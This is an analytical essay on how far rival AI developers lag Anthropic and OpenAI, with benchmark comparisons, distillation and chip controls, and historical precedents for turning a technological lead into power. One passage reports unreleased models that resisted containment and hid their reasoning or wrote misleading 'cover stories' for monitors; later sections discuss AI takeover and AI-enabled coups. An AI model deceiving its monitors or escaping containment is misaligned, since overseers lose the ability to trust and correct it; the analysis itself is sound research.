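Even if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic pulls away from its rivals only if they don't speed up as much. Outsiders can't see how fast each rival is working, so they test the models it releases. They usually pick a score and count the months from when the first developer reaches it to when the next one does.

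Measuring how far a follower lags behind the leaders is hard because companies release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely get exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this and prefers the third. An analyst can compare the follower with the earlier model that has the closest score above it, compare it with the one that has the closest score below it, or draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores and find the date when the line reaches the follower's score.

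The size of the lag depends a great deal on the date we count from. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5 and five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line between the two earlier models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag about seven months.

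A lag of this kind also measures only past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) dates each open model using the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long Z.ai took to reach an old score, not how long it would take to reach 60.

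### How quickly rivals matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, later ran both on the same tests with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these percentage scores.

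| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |

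On the hacking puzzles, Anthropic's lead lasted at most sixteen days. On PortBench, the difference between the two models is within the margin of error, so OpenAI had roughly caught up there too. But as of CAISI's July report, no other model that CAISI had tested on ExploitBench came close to Mythos Preview. That test gives a model a known flaw in the engine and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from it. Anthropic's lead was therefore either about two weeks or more than three months, depending on the hacking test.

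Chinese developers took longer. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement. Kimi K3 has also completed the attack, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) But it did so in only one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

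Whether a one-in-ten success rate counts as catching up depends on the use. An attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, nine failed attempts that set off alarms might well end the attack.

### The leading American companies

The leading American companies have very similar scores on public tests. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days before GPT-5.2 overtook it by 0.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks before GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it by 1.1 points. These margins are too small to be meaningful, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Pro alone spans about ten points.

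Anthropic was further behind on this index and has been catching up. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 5.3 points in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.0 points in April 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also concludes that the gap between the top models shrank in 2025. Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" in June.

Among models on general sale, the gap between American companies was a few months at most and was shrinking up to the spring of 2026. That doesn't settle who is ahead, because Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, nine days before Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and it had a clear lead on ExploitBench.

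### Open-weight models

Closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, have stayed between three and ten months ahead of open-weight models. The range is wide even for a single model. Evaluators matched GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, to quite different earlier models.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
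|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The British results come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Still, the lag is longest on that task, which requires a model to carry out a long plan without help. That ability matters more for automating research than the ability to answer short questions.

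Epoch AI has the most systematic estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in the world. It found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of random resamples of the test results. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

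Open models may be more than six months behind. Over the same period they trailed by eight points on average, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so open models have fallen slightly further behind on general ability. In hacking, UK AISI found that the lag shrank from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. But it warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. The tests differ, so the lag may not have grown again, but this estimate gives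 no sign that open models were still catching up.

A six-month lag is short for anyone who has to defend against these models. In the same month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

### The United States and China

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap largely overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. The average lags for the two gaps differ partly because they cover different periods.

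The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed in the first half of 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model to date. GLM-5.2 followed within months, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 puts it about six months behind.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026 by Stanford's measure. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October.

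These figures can't all describe the same quantity, since the lead did not triple between March and May. A percentage gap is also little help in judging how long it takes to catch up. Open models' eight-point deficit on Epoch's index is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, but OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that many points. And many tests are now too easy to separate the models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 90.9% on a graduate-level science test, but Claude led by 19 points on PortBench. An average over many easy tests will show a small gap even if the models are far apart on hard ones.

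The same company can also be ahead on one task and far behind on another. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see, and had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, the British and American evaluators found it well behind at hacking. The hacking result is more relevant to whether one developer could overpower the others.

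By late November 2026, there were signs that the gap might widen again. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its schedule for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computers.

Slower releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as good as planned, because a company falls one day further behind every day until its next release. Suppose each of Moonshot's models comes out six months behind the frontier and the frontier keeps moving. With a release every six months, its lag would grow from six to twelve months between releases and average nine, while with a release every year it would grow from six to eighteen months and average twelve.

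### Distillation

Developers catch up partly through distillation, in which they train their own "student" model on the outputs of the leader's "teacher" model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer as often as it likes (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

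Training one model on another's answers doesn't require many of them. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, which gave 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Later projects used other developers' models for more than answering questions. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to organise such teams.

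In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete.

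Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Everyone involved has an interest in the answer, because if distillation is the main cause, it justifies American restrictions and makes Chinese companies look like imitators. Anthropic has also blamed distillation while arguing for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), which would hold back its competitors.

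American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and one person familiar with Z.ai's GLM-5.5 told The Business Times that this had partly delayed the model, which suggests that distillation matters. But in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If this is true, Z.ai can also make progress through its own engineering. The evidence for both points is thin, since one relies on an anonymous source and the other on a company's description of its own product.

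Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it needs a teacher model that is already ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. In a takeoff, a follower that relies mainly on distillation can stay close behind a leader that sells access to its models, but it will struggle to overtake the leader, and it loses its teacher model if the leader stops selling access.

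### Publication, hiring, theft and falling costs

A company that publishes its model's weights gives rivals much more than the model's answers, because they can study the model, train it further and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford's report. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed also explain their methods, so anyone can copy them, including American companies. The leading American developers publish less about how they make their best models. Anthropic redacted this sort of information from METR's report, which kept it from Anthropic's rivals.

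Rivals can also learn what a company doesn't publish by hiring its staff. A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take code along, but will remember which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments failed. Such hiring is probably most important between the American companies, which recruit from the same pool and mostly work in the same region. Nobody can tell from public records how many months it saves, so any estimate of how much it helps rivals catch up is a guess.

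Theft could be the fastest way to close a gap, because a rival that copied a model's weights would immediately have that model. The rival would still need enough chips to run it widely, and would not necessarily know how to train the next one. A single theft would therefore help most late in AI development, when the stolen model could itself do the research needed to build its successor.

Copying aside, matching an old score takes less and less computing power. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 1/86 as much computing power as training Grok 4, though it calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer match the best models within a year.

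Chinese open models also tend to be cheaper to run. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The advantage is smaller against cheap American models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

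Falling costs make it easier for a follower to match last year's best models, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap with the leader, which can adopt the same efficient methods and apply them to more chips.

### Chips and money

Chinese developers have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and about 16 times as much as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and training one model is only part of what a company does with its chips. The difference has so far given the American companies a lead of only about half a year, but a difference of this size would give them a large advantage if research came to depend on running millions of AI workers.

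The US government is trying to widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. Export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have partly got round them by renting American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for access to large amounts of this computing power overseas. The Business Times reported that the rule could delay the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

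These measures widen the gap between countries but do little to the gaps between American companies. They might even make a takeoff concentrated in one country more likely while leaving several of those companies level with one another. One of them could pull away through hardware only if it secured chips that the others couldn't buy.

Revenue could allow it to do that, because a company that sells more can order more chips. But a follower doesn't need high revenue if investors believe in it. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025. According to CAISI, its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. A company worth that much can raise far more than it makes from sales. The advantage of being first therefore depends partly on whether investors still expect anyone else to catch up.

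### Models that companies keep to themselves

All the lags above were measured on models that evaluators could test, but developers also have stronger ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

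OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe.

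Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything the companies had made public, and said that by November many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

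Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to use the strongest models only inside the company and let customers benefit through finished products. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

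Most of this account depends on anonymous sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But Anthropic has shown that its unreleased models are capable of remarkable work, since one of its mathematicians used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both companies have such models, so the account doesn't show which is ahead. It is more relevant to the gap between these two companies and everyone who has to learn from what they release.

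Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models immediately. If the follower matches the leader's public model four months after its release, the real lag is seven months. If both developers wait three months, the delays cancel out and the real lag is four months. Public scores understate the lead when the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. If the leader never releases its best model, public scores can't measure the lead.

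Public tests also understate the lead. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models about four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests this is because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. CAISI's results fit this explanation, since GLM-5.2 was within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points behind on the private PortBench. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. UK AISI, however, may have slightly overstated the lead because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of open models.

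A developer can also widen its lead by keeping a model private. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and the developer can meanwhile use it to improve the next one. If Anthropic trains its public models on data from an internal model, rivals can still gain some of the internal model's abilities from the public ones, but later and indirectly. The larger lead that secrecy allows is one reason Cotra would like companies to have to sell any model they use themselves.

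### Development, provision and control

Barnett's three dimensions of concentration help explain why people look at these figures and disagree about whether AI is concentrated. Development is concentrated at the top, where three American companies have traded the lead, but at least three Chinese companies have been within about eight months of them. A lag of that size hardly matters for most businesses, but it could become a very large capability gap during an intelligence explosion.

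Older AI abilities are available from more providers than the newest ones. Anyone with suitable servers can offer GLM-5.2 to customers, and CAISI ran it on rented servers without involving Z.ai. Any number of providers can therefore offer roughly the abilities of late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic was the provider of Mythos Preview's abilities, and it chose the customers.

Control over how models are used differs even more. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards and use it however they like, and no company can take it back. Millions of customers choose what to use a closed model for, but the developer can refuse their requests or cut off their access. Only the company's own staff can use an internal model, and executives decide which staff get access. If Anthropic and OpenAI sold only finished products, they might serve as many customers as they do now, but those customers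 would have no say in what the strongest models were used for.

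## History and strategy: whether a lead in AI would give power over others

A developer can have the best AI without having power over anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that no other developer could match at building attacks on a web browser. A month earlier, the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and the company's only recourse was to sue. To dominate others, a leader would also need weapons, money or people who obey it, and its rivals would have to fail to respond in time.

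### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as enough for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could soon give someone such an advantage, and that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine.

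1. AI takes over AI research, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to invent new weapons and produce them in huge numbers.
3. The leader disarms its rivals at little cost to itself, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the third step, because a country that has fallen far behind can still destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this protection, because better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Amadori and colleagues also list cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

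These defences would have to be nearly perfect. If a rival fires 500 warheads and the defence stops 99% of them, five still arrive. Few governments would risk that just to get ahead, though a misaligned AI or an unusually reckless ruler might.

The leader might not have to attack. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States offering China a deal once it is clear who will win. China would give up building the most advanced AI, and in return the United States would share the benefits of its own AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would accept because it would expect to lose a fight, so the deal depends on the same military superiority.

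### Why a lead might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI would probably let its owner dominate rivals who had only today's systems, but they doubt that it would do so against rivals who were slightly behind. If we number the levels of AI capability, level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over level 15 but not over level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, not just on arriving first.

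Research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that a country is unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A lab that designs a better drone still has to get a factory to build a million of them, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow.

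Rivals can also act while they are behind. They can steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no AI company could currently stop a determined state from doing so. They put the companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, on which only level five protects against the most capable states. If theft fails, a state that expects an enemy to dominate it has a strong motive to sabotage the enemy's data centres or fire missiles at them.

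An intelligence explosion could produce a very large gap between the leader and everyone else before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would make the developer more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but a weaker one against expecting power to become concentrated, because if the AI could dominate everyone, power would be as concentrated as if a government controlled it.

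Their doubts about whether racing would bring domination also do less to discourage it than they suggest. In their example, which uses made-up payoffs, two countries each get 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the other gets 0. The country that races alone would get 4 if this brought domination, but they lower the figure to 3 because domination is uncertain, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, however, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. Their case against racing therefore relies mostly on their other claims, that racing is dangerous for everyone and provokes rivals to race too.

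### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For four years, only the United States had bombs that could each destroy a city. It used two of them against Japan, which surrendered within days, but gained no comparable power over the Soviet Union. During the monopoly, the Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months.

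One reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

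The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb because the technology spread. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The United States also overestimated its lead. Two months before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for it was mid-1953.

The case supports Ding and Dafoe's point that numbers matter, since the United States was years ahead in science but still short of weapons. But American leaders had little wish to start another war. A government willing to kill millions of people might have gained more from the same monopoly, especially in 1949, when the United States had many more bombs. So we can't infer from this case what a more ruthless leader could do with a similar lead, and we can infer even less about an AI that could build weapons much faster.

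### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger power.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, with more than 200,000 in its capital alone. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the region.

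Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, kidnapped him and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro then killed him and found allies among the Inca generals. It still took the Spanish until 1572 to put down the last resistance.

Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, and he had no help from disease. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, so merchants could keep shipping goods through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Afonso's success when he writes that Afonso had completed his plan by that year.

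The conquerors' advantages were steel armour, horses, guns, better ships and experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo thinks this experience made them better at strategy and diplomacy than the people they attacked. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

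Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as mostly a matter of getting people to obey. A conqueror needs to beat one opponent, recruit allies from the losers and the bystanders, and use them against the next, so he doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined. An AI could similarly start with a few human followers and gain power over the rest of the world in stages. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare the conquistadors to a country that alone has superintelligence, because its power would be overwhelming. Kokotajlo's version is more worrying, because it would apply to a much smaller lead.

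Several readers objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquerors won. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico, but Kokotajlo replied that it arrived only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. Even if the lesson is limited to chaotic times, it could apply to AI, since a fast takeoff could be chaotic.

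The results lasted for very different lengths of time. Spain held Mexico for 300 years, partly because settlers and officials followed the soldiers. Portugal never fully controlled Asian trade, and the Dutch took Malacca, one of its most important ports, in 1641. The Dutch had ships and guns as good as Portugal's, so the Portuguese had lost the advantage that won them the port.

### Britain's industrial lead

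Britain industrialised first, from about the 1780s. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 20% in 1860 and peaked at 23% in 1880, although it had only about 2% of the world's people. By 1900, the United States had overtaken it, with 24% to Britain's 19%.

Britain tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the design of its machines, and he soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. Other countries copied, hired and bought what they needed, and some had more people and raw materials than Britain did.

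Britain's industrial lead gave it great power over countries that had not industrialised. In the war of 1839 to 1842, its steamships and guns forced China to hand over Hong Kong and open five ports to trade. The lead was much less useful against other European powers. Britain never came close to ruling the continent, and when it fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s, it relied heavily on its alliance with France.

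This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that the size of the gap matters. If the same is true of AI, the American companies' current leads over one another would be too small to give any of them much power over the rest, while countries with no advanced AI or access to it would be far more vulnerable.

### How far to trust these precedents

Kokotajlo started with two famous victories, so his sample may leave out similar expeditions that failed. He argues that three such conquests by people from the same corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He also points out that he predicted a third case, then found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. But he was looking for a success, and history has enough conquerors that such a search would probably turn one up.

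When an audience member asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who was sent to arrest Cortés in 1520 and was defeated by him, led one of the worst expeditions. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. But Florida had no empire to capture. Both of the large empires in the Americas fell, which makes the conquerors' record look better.

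Kokotajlo says that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and a single clear case is enough to show that. But to say how often it happens, or how likely a leading AI developer would be to succeed, we would need a list of everyone who had a similar advantage, including those who never tried to use it. Nobody seems to have made one. We also can't estimate these odds from the examples of Britain and the atomic bomb, because people remember them for how important they were.

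Everyone who held these leads also had to persuade other people to fight and work for them. Cortés needed his allies and Truman the support of voters. An AI developer might need far fewer people, so these historical cases could be a poor guide.

### Why coups need many people

A company or president that used AI to overpower their own country would be staging a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two main kinds. In a military coup, officers seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. This happened in Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson thinks that established democracies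 resist military coups well but executive coups less well.

Davidson's account of military coups draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so most want to be on whichever side is going to win. The plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. They often capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they gather the commanders in a room and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

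This explains how a minority can win. Suppose a tenth of the army backs the coup and two thirds prefer the old government. The two thirds could easily stop it, but if none of them know how the others feel, each may decide it is safer to keep quiet. Similarly, local rulers were more likely to join Cortés once they expected him to win.

The plotters also need people after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave power back to a more democratic one. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and a government can't easily run hospitals, ports and tax offices if the staff won't cooperate.

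AI labour could remove both of these checks by replacing the soldiers who have to choose a side and the officials who might refuse. An executive coup would also become easier, because a president who depends on fewer supporters has fewer people to persuade at each step. Davidson thinks current law might allow the United States to program military robots to obey the president. Controlling even a small share of the robots could be enough, since the plotters would win if 10% were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

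The example also shows how automation could make a coup harder. The plotters win because most of the robots do nothing. If the army instead built robots to defend the constitution, a false radio announcement might not affect them, since their actions would not depend on whose side the others were on.

### A company facing its own state

Cotra argues that a state could come to depend on one company's AI without anyone planning a coup. People will need AI to protect them from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and the police may need it to stop assassins who use drones. A company far ahead of its rivals might be the only one whose AI was good enough for these jobs.

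Cotra compares a government whose AI obeyed the company that made it, instead of the chain of command, to one staffed by foreign double agents. To prevent this, she would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing the models, and to submit to independent checks.

The British East India Company is a precedent for a company overpowering states. At Plassey in 1757, its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 soldiers against some 50,000. He won mainly because he had persuaded Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, to hold his troops back. By 1765 the company was collecting Bengal's taxes, and by the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000.

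But the East India Company never overpowered Britain. In 1773, when it ran short of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it. In 1784 Parliament put its political decisions under government supervision, and in 1858 the British state took over its territories. The company depended on Parliament for its charter, its directors lived in London, and its army was far away in India. An AI company's executives and data centres are also within its government's reach, but its AI could operate at home, inside the government's own computers.

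Governments may also see the danger and step in early. A reader of Cotra's post thought it much more likely that the US government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The president's staff could then decide which models the companies release and what values they give them. That would protect the state from the company, but the reader noted that it would also concentrate power.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives reasons to doubt that governments would act in time. The leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. The labs also have far more money to spend on AI. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal thinks the United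 States has no settled balance of power between AI companies and the state, and his main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Until early 2026, it was the only company that had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

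Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

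Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law.

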